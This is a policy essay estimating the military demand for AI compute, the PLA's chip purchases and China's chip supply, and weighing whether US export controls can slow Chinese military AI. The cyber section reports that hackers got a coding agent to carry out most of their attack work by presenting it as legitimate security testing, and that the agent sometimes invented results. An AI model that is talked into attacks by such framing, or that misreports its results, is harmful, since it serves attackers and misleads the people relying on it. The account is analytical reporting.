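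Most people had used it lightly. By May 2026, 1.3 million users had entered 57 million prompts and uploaded 6.9 million documents, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is 44 prompts per person in over five months, or about 350,000 prompts a day. If a model with 37 billion active parameters read 10,000 tokens and wrote 1,000 for each prompt, this would have kept about ten H100s busy. The 870,000 sessions with AI agents might double that, assuming each session used a million tokens, most of them read rather than written. Gemini may well be several times larger than that model, but even a hundred H100s would cost a tiny fraction of the world's largest military budget.

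Some users were also frustrated. One official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home as in four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil couldn't be connected to other software, such as an email inbox. Those connections allow agents to write code or work through files for hours, so removing the restriction would probably greatly increase the computing needed.

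Maven's language tools search intelligence reports, draft summaries and suggest courses of action. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. During the 38-day air war against Iran, Maven's use peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day, according to *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Pentagon called this a 4,425% rise, which implies an earlier peak of about 440 million. Stanley separately said agents used 894 million tokens a day, so the 20 billion was probably far above a normal day.

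Processing 20 billion tokens a day with the same 37-billion-parameter model takes 43 H100s if the tokens are all input and 170 if they are all output. A model ten times as large would need 430 to 1,700. So the language work on the busiest known day of an air campaign with 13,000 targets would have needed at most a thousandth of OpenAI's chips.

Yet officials keep complaining about a shortage. Stanley said in May that his biggest fear was "really not the adversary" but whether computing could keep up with demand. James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, told Harper that part of the problem is that the Pentagon can't train a model on classified data in ordinary commercial data centers. It needs secure ones, and it wants some of them near the fighting. A country can have 20 times as many chips as its military needs and still have too few in buildings with the necessary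 security and network connections.

Money is another limit. The US Army offered its personnel unlimited tokens in May 2026, but the pool ran out by mid-June and the Army reinstated limits, according to TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage*. The Army may have used up the tokens it had paid for. In September, Stanley proposed solving the problem by matching the size of the model to the task, which could save a factor of 30 or more for sorting messages.

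The officials are also planning for agents, and here their concern seems justified. A heavy user with an expensive commercial account can use 250,000 tokens a day, according to Breaking Defense. If all 3 million personnel used that many, and the model wrote a tenth of the tokens, the 37-billion model would need about 2,100 H100s. If each person instead had agents using 10 million tokens a day, the same model would need 84,000, and one ten times as large would need 840,000, nearly half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Office work by millions of people could therefore take far more computing than reading every intercept.

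### Cyber operations

In most intelligence work, the quality of the enemy's AI makes little difference. A year-old model translates an intercepted call as well as it did when it was new. The enemy's AI matters more when breaking into computer networks, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and attackers can't use a flaw once it has been fixed. An attacker whose model is six months behind will tend to find flaws that defenders could have found six months ago. Cyber operations therefore depend more on having a frontier model than any other military use of language models does.

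The advantage is smaller in practice because many organizations are slow to install fixes. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. The hackers presented the work to the model as legitimate security testing, and it carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and the model sometimes invented results, so people had to check them. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the attacks observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. The group needed no advanced chips of its own because it was using an American company's.

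Anthropic could shut that group out, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. So for an armed force that wants to hack in secret, the best open-weight model may matter more than the best closed one. Three groups measured the gap between them in 2026:

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models in cyber |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
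| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber ability for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by the summer. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, found that the model, released in June, was similar in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. Epoch AI's October estimate of the cyber gap was higher than its figure for general ability, where open-weight models had been about four months behind since January. The groups used different tests, so the difference between July and October doesn't prove that the gap had started to grow again.

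A model a few months behind the frontier can still be much less capable when the frontier advances suddenly, as it did in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got weaker results from them.

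Running the attacks takes a modest amount of computing. AISI's simulated network has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to get through. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, that many tokens require 7.4×10^18 FLOP, or between 5 and 21 hours on one H100, depending on how much the model writes. A thousand attempts a day would need 210 to 860 H100s. The real number would be lower, because a model can reuse its earlier computations on text it has already read. At list prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

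Open-weight models are already good enough for some serious cyberattacks. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the source code of the fix is public for a while before users get the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Attackers using this method don't need to find a new flaw, but they have to attack before users get the update.

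Training a model with these abilities takes far more computing than running it. The computing used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If computing alone explained the gap of six and a half months between the leading closed model and the open-weight one, the closed model would have used about 2.4 times as much in training. Better training methods and data explain part of the gap too, and Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 for some of its skills.

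Continued access to such models also depends on the companies that make them. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks in August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. A longer delay would keep the model from foreign armies and criminals but might not keep it from the PLA, since the Chinese government could ask Z.ai for a copy before publication.

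## How much computing the Chinese military buys and how much China has

The PLA publishes some of its purchasing documents. A unit that wants equipment often issues a tender, which describes the goods and invites companies to bid, and it may later publish the winner and the price. Researchers have collected thousands of these documents. The documents rarely show whether a supplier delivered anything, and they contain little information about how well Chinese military AI works. But they give a rough idea of how many chips the PLA tries to buy, which is a useful check on the estimates so far.

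### Many tenders, mostly small

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examined 24 public contracts that PLA units and state-owned defense companies awarded in 2020. Its researchers could identify 97 AI chips in purchase records, nearly all designed by the American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi. Some were probably not for training models, since Xilinx and Microsemi are best known for FPGAs, configurable chips that suit electronic warfare. Even if all 97 had been A100s, Nvidia's best chip that year, they would equal only about 31 H100-equivalents, because an A100 has 31.5% of an H100's speed.

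Twenty-four contracts are a small sample. The PLA also often bought finished AI systems from companies and universities, and a contract for a finished system doesn't have to list the chips used to develop it.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, reviewed a much larger set of more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024. Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes robots, virtual reality and data collection. One unit wanted software to control more than 80 aircraft at once, and another wanted AI to detect and analyze ultra-shortwave radio signals. None of the tenders was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues take as a sign that the PLA is experimenting.

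Small, short projects can't use much computing. If each of the 9,000 projects had kept a server with eight H100s busy for six months, together they would have used an average of 18,000 H100s over the two years, about 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The true number must be far lower, because many of the tenders were for products like robots and cameras that need no data-center chips of their own.

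In April 2026 two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, gave examples of tenders that mention specific chips or models. These are easier to compare with the earlier estimates:

- In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model how objects look to radar and infrared sensors, with help from language models of 70 billion and 32 billion parameters. That is half of the 31 H100s in the central estimate for training all of the PLA's target recognizers.
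- In July 2024 a unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide V100 or A100 chips. A core-hour is one processor core working for an hour, so nine servers with 128 cores each could do the job in a year. If the unit had wanted all 10 million hours on A100s, it would have needed about 1,140 of them for a year, or 360 H100-equivalents.
- In August 2025 a unit asked for a system built on a DeepSeek model that could translate, answer questions, analyze flight paths and compare images. Other tenders wanted DeepSeek models for a cyber training range and for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles. Two servers with eight H100s each can run DeepSeek-V3, so a hundred such systems would take 1,600 H100s.

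McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of tenders from between 2023 and 2026 for American-designed AI hardware, but they caution that the documents don't show how much of it the PLA uses.

### The largest contract

The most detailed count of chip models comes from WireScreen, an American company that sells data on Chinese businesses. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarizes an analysis of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of those records name a chip model. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58, and the H800 in 17. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips.

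The largest contract in the analysis is for a cluster of 474 nodes, or servers, at the National University of Defense Technology, where researchers developed SARATR-X. It cost 396 million yuan, about $55 million. WireScreen names neither the chip model nor the number of chips per node, so converting the cluster to H100-equivalents takes two assumptions. AI servers commonly hold eight chips:

- with A100s: 474 × 8 × 0.315 ≈ 1,200 H100-equivalents
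- with H100s: 474 × 8 ≈ 3,800 H100-equivalents

The price per node fits A100s better than H100s. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, a Reuters investigation (Baptista, 2026), reported that in 2026 a Shenzhen institution paid about 81,000 yuan for each of its A100s and Shenzhen University about 257,000 for each of its H100s, both restricted chips. The defense university paid 835,000 yuan per node, which would cover eight A100s, with 190,000 yuan left for the rest of the server and the network, but only three H100s. At either chip price, 396 million yuan spent entirely on chips would buy about 1,500 H100-equivalents. Prices may have been different when the university signed the contract, and some of the nodes may have had no AI chips. The calculations below use 1,200 H100-equivalents.

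That one cluster could have done the year's work for target recognition, drones and electronic warfare, which would take about 560 chips in total under the central estimates. But it is small by civilian standards. Reuters' *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) identified more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips, over 50 times the value of the university's contract.

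### Chips for other work

Some of this demand has nothing to do with AI. In January 2024 a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force required its new servers, with A100-class chips, to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Computers usually store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash. Hashcat scrambles enormous numbers of guesses in the same way until one matches a stolen hash. GPUs are good at this because they can try many guesses at once.

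Engineers also use GPUs to simulate physics. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, rented at least 24 A100s in April 2026 to simulate structures and fluid flow, according to Baptista. It also bought two H200s and rented four servers with eight GPUs each, two with H200s, one with A100s and one with A800s. Together these come to about 31 H100-equivalents, a quarter of which is the 24 A100s for physics.

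### Adding up the visible demand

Most of the records that name a chip have no published quantity, so any total depends on how many chips a typical order includes. The 2020 contracts averaged four, the 2026 university orders ranged from one to 24, and the PLA laboratory wanted 16. The table assumes eight chips per order. It also assumes that each of the 540 records names a single model, and it counts the roughly 218 that name some other chip as A100 orders.

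| Records | Chips, at eight per record | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (177) | 1,416 | 450 |
| A800 (70) | 560 | 180 |
| H100 (58) | 464 | 460 |
| H800 (17) | 136 | 140 |
| Other models (218) | 1,744 | 550 |
| Defense university cluster | 3,792 | 1,200 |
| Rented GPU time | 228 | 230 |
| Total | about 8,300 | about 3,200 |

The last item is a 20-million-yuan agreement between the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force and Paratera, a company that rents out computing. Baptista found a Chinese university paying 10 yuan an hour for each H800. At that price, 20 million yuan buys two million chip-hours, enough to run 228 H800s continuously for a year.

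For comparison, the less demanding versions of the jobs estimated in earlier sections would need about 1,650 H100s in total. These jobs include training models for target recognition, drones and electronic warfare; running detectors on satellite images and 10,000 video feeds; reading a billion messages a day with a small model that passes 1% to a large one; transcribing calls; and answering questions from 50,000 analysts. The total would be about 16,500 H100s if large models watched every feed and reasoned about every message, and the force also ran a thousand AI cyberattacks a day.

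The visible purchases fall between these totals, which suggests the estimates are reasonable in size. It doesn't confirm them, because some of the purchases are for work other than AI and nobody knows what the PLA runs on most of the chips.

### What China has

Aqib Zakaria counted China's computing power by source in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026. The figures cover chips acquired through roughly the end of 2025.

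| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The first three rows add up to 1.8 million inside China, about 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide and close to the 10% share mentioned earlier. With the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, the total is 2.8 million. The rented computing is the least certain because it depends on guesses about who uses which data centers in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. The PLA would have good reason not to send secret data to those data centers.

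ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino started instead from the computing that Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two men worked separately and compared results only at the end. But Corvino's method involved much more guessing, so the match may be partly luck. In a speech that a reader pointed out under Zakaria's article, a Chinese official gave a national total of 1.59×10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2025. If that is 16-bit speed, it equals 1.6 million H100s, not far from Zakaria's figure for chips inside China.

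Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese-designed chips, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of that of the largest American site. Epoch AI estimates its size from company disclosures and satellite images of its cooling equipment. A building that opened by August 2026 added 40,000 H100-equivalents, roughly doubling the site's computing power. That addition is more than twelve times the PLA's visible demand. Epoch expects another building to bring the total to 104,000 in late December 2026.

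### New supply in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship, but nearly half of all the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025. About 430,000 of the chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier years, and it can't count on getting more. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory that is easier to get. The slower memory reduces performance when generating text, but much less when processing intercepts or searching images.

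In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make one million chips in 2026, or two million in a high case. At Epoch's conversion rates, that is 640,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents. The chips' real performance is probably lower. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the Ascend 910C, one of Huawei's main AI chips, performs 60% as well as an H100, although its rated speed is 77% of an H100's.

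Imports could have added nearly as much computing as Huawei did. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the US Commerce Department approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips bound for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list them as "Approved, not shipped", this time largely because the Chinese government withheld permission for large-scale imports. It wants companies to depend less on American technology. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If they had crossed the border, they would have increased the stock of computing inside China by about a third.

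Several Chinese internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, those sales come to 80,000 H200s, or 80,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than a tenth of Huawei's output for the year.

### How many chips leak through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the computing power in the country.

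Epoch estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in two ways. For the first estimate, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, a total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. After adjusting for false allegations, chips that never arrived, and undetected smuggling, Epoch got a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the volume each one handles, which gave 700,000.

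The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch assumes about 25%, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It based the 25% partly on research on tax evasion, where investigators face a similar problem.

Other published figures often go back to the same source. The Wire China, for example, cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Zakaria used their estimate for 2024 and extended their method to 2025, and Epoch adapted the same method for the gray market. The three estimates agree partly because they share assumptions, so their agreement is little evidence that those assumptions are right.

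### The military's share

If all of the PLA's visible demand of 3,200 H100-equivalents were still in use, it would take up these shares of China's supply:

| Compared with | H100-equivalents | Visible military demand |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger data center | 81,000 | 4% |
| Smuggled chips through 2025 (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 0.5% |
| Huawei's output in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 880,000 | 0.4% |
| Chips inside China, end of 2025 | 1,820,000 | 0.2% |
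| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2,840,000 | 0.1% |

The military's share stays small even under assumptions that raise it. If every one of the 3,800 records was for eight H100s and the defense university's cluster used H100s too, the total would be about 34,000 H100s. If China's legal, smuggled and domestic chips were all at the low end of their ranges, the country would have had 1.15 million H100-equivalents, and the military's share would be 3%.

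Nvidia makes a similar argument in its own defense. A company spokesperson told The Wire China that it was silly to suggest the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", because China has enough domestic chips for all its military needs "with millions to spare". A few dozen is too low, because the university cluster alone probably has more chips than that, whoever made them. Millions is roughly right as a count of existing chips, since Zakaria's figures add up to about 2.4 million Chinese-designed chips. But those chips are in use, and Chinese companies, which are short of computing power, would have to give up any that the PLA took.

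Another Nvidia spokesperson said that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than the procurement documents show, according to a New York Times article cited by Tom's Hardware. That is a fair point about frontier models, but sixteen H100s are more than enough to train a target recognizer.

Even if domestic chips are enough, the PLA keeps asking for American ones because Nvidia's software is more mature than Huawei's. Engineers who have written programs for Nvidia's software would also have to adapt them, and a small laboratory buying sixteen chips may not find that worth the trouble. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, a short summary of WireScreen's findings, writes that procurement records frequently disguised American chips inside "domestic" Chinese servers.

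### What the records leave out

The count could be too high. WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages among suppliers, and The Wire China points out that the records don't show whether restricted chips reached the military. Some chips from 2019 will also have worn out or become too slow to be worth running.

The estimate of the PLA's purchases is more likely to be too low. The PLA does not publish its classified purchases, which probably include its most important systems. A missile maker can buy chips for its own laboratory and charge the PLA only for the missile. Units can rent computing from commercial clouds, or pay a company for a finished service without specifying the hardware. WireScreen looked for export-controlled chips, so its count may miss many purchases of Huawei chips, and a good number of the tenders that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology.

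Real demand would have to be about six times the visible demand to take up 1% of the chips inside China at the end of 2025, which is easy to believe. Taking up 10% would require 182,000 H100-equivalents, or 57 times the visible demand. At $50,000 each, including data centers, they would cost $9 billion. The PLA could afford that, since China's official defense budget was around $250 billion in 2025, but it would be a very different program from the one in the tenders.

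Training a model with 10^26 FLOP would take the PLA 29,000 H100s for 100 days, which is nine times its visible demand but less than 2% of the chips inside China. The PLA would need a large share of the national supply only if it ran something like a frontier lab of its own or gave AI agents to most of its personnel. Matching OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would have taken nearly all of China's.

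A military data center of that size would be hard to hide from satellites because its cooling equipment would reveal it, as it does at Horinger. But satellite images can't show whose programs are running inside a commercial data center, so the PLA could use tens of thousands of chips there without anyone outside China noticing.

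## Which military uses can be held back by denying computing power

The PLA's visible purchases amount to about 0.2% of the AI chips inside China, so export controls might seem unable to affect the Chinese military at all. But a shortage of computing power can hold back a military use in three ways:

- Blocking: the armed force can't have the capability at all, because building it or running even one copy takes more chips than the force can get.
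- Limiting: the force has the capability, but not enough chips to use it everywhere it would like.
- Delaying: the force gets the capability later than it otherwise would.

A shortage of chips can limit how widely the PLA uses AI agents for staff work, but it can't block them entirely, because a few servers can run an agent for one general. Giving agents to all of the PLA's roughly 2 million active personnel would take about 560,000 H100s, assuming 10 million tokens per person per day and a model with 370 billion active parameters. If the PLA could take a tenth of the chips inside China, or 182,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of its personnel could have agents. The rest would have to wait until the model needed less computing power or China got more chips.

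People who argue about export controls often use evidence of one of these effects to claim another. PLA units already ask for systems built on DeepSeek's models, which shows that the controls haven't blocked language models in the Chinese military. These requests don't show whether the PLA could run the models for everyone, or whether it would have better ones by now if China had more chips.

### The skeptics' argument

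The case that chip controls can't weaken China's military goes roughly like this:

1. Military AI now in the field needs little computing.
2. No outside power can deny a country that little.
3. No important military use needs much more.
4. So denying computing power doesn't hold back military AI.

The conclusion depends heavily on the claim that no important military use needs much more computing power. Without that claim, the argument shows only that denying computing power can't hold back the kinds of AI that armed forces already use.

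In January 2026, Gupta and Reddie, at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the most developed argument against the belief that AI becomes more dangerous in proportion to its training compute. They call this belief the "LLM Mirage". In their view, modern war rewards the side that can destroy expensive equipment with cheap weapons, so a small model that helps an attack drone hit its target can matter more than a giant general-purpose model. They would keep limits on hardware but want the government to base them on tests of what AI systems can do in weapons-related tasks.

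Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CNN in July 2025 that nobody had to worry about China's military using American technology because the military can't rely on it, Semafor reported. He said that Washington could cut off the supply at any time and that China already has plenty of computing capacity, including its own supercomputers (quoted more fully in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech*). Nvidia has a commercial interest in this view. Huang was still defending sales to China in December 2026, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

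Zhou Chenming, of a military think tank in Beijing, said in October 2023 that the PLA's weapons run mostly on 45- and 28-nanometer chips and don't need AI chips like the A100 or H100 (SCMP, *New US export limits on AI chips won't affect PLA immediately*). The numbers refer to generations of manufacturing technology, and the 28-nanometer generation dates from around 2011. Zhou accepted that the military also needs supercomputers and language models, but said China had developed its own chips for them, as Huawei had with the Kirin 9000s. But the Kirin is a phone chip, and making one doesn't show that China can produce enough AI chips to fill its data centers.

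### What fielded systems need

The skeptics are largely right that denying computing power would not hold back the military AI now in the field. In the central estimates, training all the models for target recognition, drones and electronic warfare takes about 560 chips. The finished models run on gaming cards, small modules or configurable chips.

Gupta and Reddie support this point with a comparison that overstates the difference in model size. They write that Ukraine uses models with millions of parameters, about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest language models, on Jetson Orin modules that are roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. But the small version of YOLOv8, a detector from the family common in Ukraine, has about 11 million parameters, and Google's smallest Gemma 3 language model has 270 million, only about 25 times as many.

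Counting parameters also understates how much computing an image network needs. The small version of YOLOv8 needs as much computing to process one frame of video as a language model with 14.5 billion parameters needs for one token.

Both ratios concern running a finished model, whereas export controls on data-center chips mainly affect training and large-scale use. Comparing training compute would have supported the argument better. Training Grok 4 took about 560 million times as much compute as fine-tuning the small YOLOv8 on 100,000 pictures. But a small onboard model can still require a large training run. Tesla, for example, has a training cluster of 67,000 H100-equivalents.

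Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, describes military demand very differently. In CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, he recalls that the Pentagon's ordinary computers were useless for Project Maven, so the project had to buy "lots and lots" of GPUs. Maven's budget eventually passed $250 million a year, and a significant share went to computing.

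If Maven spent $100 million in one year on eight-V100 servers, at their 2017 list price of $149,000 each, it could have bought about 5,400 V100s. Together, those chips have the same peak 16-bit speed as about 680 H100s. An amount of computing that looked enormous to the Pentagon a few years ago would therefore take up only a small part of a modern data center. Allen and the skeptics can both be right, because the amount of computing that counts as large has grown.

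### Denying a few hundred chips

The PLA's visible purchases amount to 0.2% of the AI chips in China. The radar training for SARATR-X, a PLA-linked model, used eight gaming graphics cards. Controls on new sales don't remove chips already in the country, so the skeptics' claim that nobody can deny such small amounts is hard to dispute.

Allen explains that the 2022 rules cover all of China because resellers there got around earlier rules, which barred sales only to Chinese military users. A country-wide rule closes that route, but it can deny chips to a small military buyer only by denying them to almost everyone else in the country. Some controlled chips also get through despite the rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that some of the company's chips were diverted to China, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted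 to China*.

Chips that the rules allow can replace better ones, up to a point. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, examined the published code and documentation of Hunyuan-Large, a leading open-weight model of its time. They found that the Chinese company Tencent had trained it on Nvidia's weaker H20s. They credit the H20 with three quarters of the H100's performance, but its peak 16-bit speed is only about 15% of the H100's. That makes a large difference to the number of chips. The model has 52 billion active parameters, and Tencent reported using 7 trillion tokens:

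6 × 52 billion × 7 trillion ≈ 2.2×10^24 FLOP

At 40% utilization, a medium-sized training run takes 100 days on 630 H100s or 4,300 of the weaker H20s. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 980,000 H20s over the same period. Being limited to weaker chips makes a medium-sized run more expensive and the largest runs close to impossible.

Controls on chipmaking equipment might matter more for the chips inside weapons than controls on AI chips do. Andrei Chang, of the military magazine Kanwa Asian Defence, told SCMP in 2023 that stockpiles would protect the PLA for two or three years. Chang expected trouble after that because armed forces have to replace such chips often and China made all of its own with foreign tools. But *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that Chinese companies had become increasingly competitive at making older kinds of chips by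 June 2026.

This is also a problem for Gupta and Reddie's own proposal. If tests showed that a gaming card is enough to build a dangerous target recognizer, a limit based on the results would have to cover gaming cards, which millions of people buy. For uses that need so little computing power, a government would do better to protect the data, such as radar images of its own ships.

### Uses that need far more

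The claim that no important military use needs much more computing is the weakest part of the skeptics' argument. Gupta and Reddie themselves count finding unknown software flaws and writing working attacks among the most dangerous AI capabilities. They suggest that less restricted hardware is enough for cyber operations. It is enough to run an attack, which can take a single H100 less than a day, but someone first has to train a good enough model, and the best ones come from labs with around a million H100-equivalents.

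Several other uses could also take tens of thousands of chips or more, including agents for a whole armed force, wargames in which language models play thousands of commanders, and drones that must act correctly without a human to check them. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made a similar distinction in 2023 when he told the South China Morning Post that the controls would affect whatever the military does that is "computing intensive", such as training or running frontier models.

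In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Mulvenon (2025), an intelligence specialist at the American firm Pamir Consulting, told the Senate that the PLA is rebuilding its command system around AI. He said this requires "vast amounts of AI chips, data centers, and compute", most of all for the systems that find and strike targets, but gave no number. Searching images and sorting intercepts for such a system would take a few thousand chips at most, so the PLA would need vast amounts only if it also ran large models on nearly everything or gave AI agents to much of its staff.

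Bresnick takes a position between the two camps. He concedes that computer vision often doesn't require advanced chips, so stricter controls wouldn't endanger China's military AI "across the board". But they could still keep the PLA from using AI as broadly as it wants, because combining data from many sensors, running language models and supporting commanders' decisions all require advanced computing.

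Of these uses, cyber operations are important because a better model can break into systems that a weaker one can't. The others may matter less. An agent that drafts reports, for example, may only save time, while a better missile seeker sinks ships. Nobody has published good evidence about how much language models would change the outcome of a war.

### The supporters' argument

Supporters of the controls don't need to show that the PLA buys many chips. Their argument goes through the companies that supply its models:

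1. The PLA takes its best general-purpose models from commercial labs.
2. Those labs are short of computing power.
3. A lab with less computing power produces good models later.
4. So denying chips to the labs also slows down the PLA.

McFaul and Bresnick supply most of the evidence that the PLA depends on the labs. They have seen tenders for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek, with intended uses that include a system for "psychological attack" and propaganda. As far as they know, companies rather than the government build China's most capable models. However, a secret military model might not appear in public tenders, and China has enough chips to train one.

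In January 2026 the House committee on competition with China said that Nvidia's products had helped DeepSeek and so supported a model used by the PLA, according to AFP's *US lawmakers say Nvidia AI tech 'powering China's military'* (2026).

*China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025) cites Chinese executives as evidence of China's shortage of computing power. In July 2024 DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem, but that bans on advanced chips were. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called limited computing resources the most severe problem. Allen considers the gap in computing power the United States' largest single advantage over China in AI. Allen was still making the case a year later in an interview, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (Martin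 and Al-Waheidi, 2026).

Export controls are only one cause of the shortage. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan blamed both the controls and limited capital, especially for start-ups. The Chinese government's limits on importing H200s have made the shortage worse. Bresnick reports that officials have considered reserving H200s for advanced research while telling labs to run their finished models on Chinese chips.

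It is harder to say how much the shortage slows the labs. Allen reports Liang's estimate that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power for the same result. Allen attributes this to their having to use H800s, which have slower links between chips than H100s. A fourfold gap seems too large to come from slower links alone, so some of it may come from less efficient training methods.

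### Downloads, copying and models that are good enough

Open-weight models seem to undermine the whole argument for denying computing power, because the PLA can download one without owning the chips that trained it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several benchmarks. A general ability that needs a data center today may therefore run on a gaming computer next year.

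Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, and these labs are short of chips. Supporters of chip restrictions can reasonably reply that if the shortage slows these labs, it also lowers the quality of the models the PLA can download. This argument would fail if an American company released the weights of a frontier model.

Another way around the controls is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. McFaul and Bresnick mention reports that Chinese labs have done this with American models. It can be very cheap. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, a billion tokens of answers cost $25,000, and fine-tuning a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on them takes about six H100-days. But the lab must already have a capable model to fine-tune, and it needs access to the stronger one, which the American company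 can try to cut off. A lab that relies on distillation also depends on others to advance the frontier, and it still needs chips to run the model afterwards.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, puts more weight on ingenuity. It points to DeepSeek, which used memory and synthetic data more efficiently to produce a strong model at far lower cost than its American competitors. It also acknowledges that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. More efficient methods help a lab with many chips as much as one with few, unless the better-supplied lab fails to learn them.

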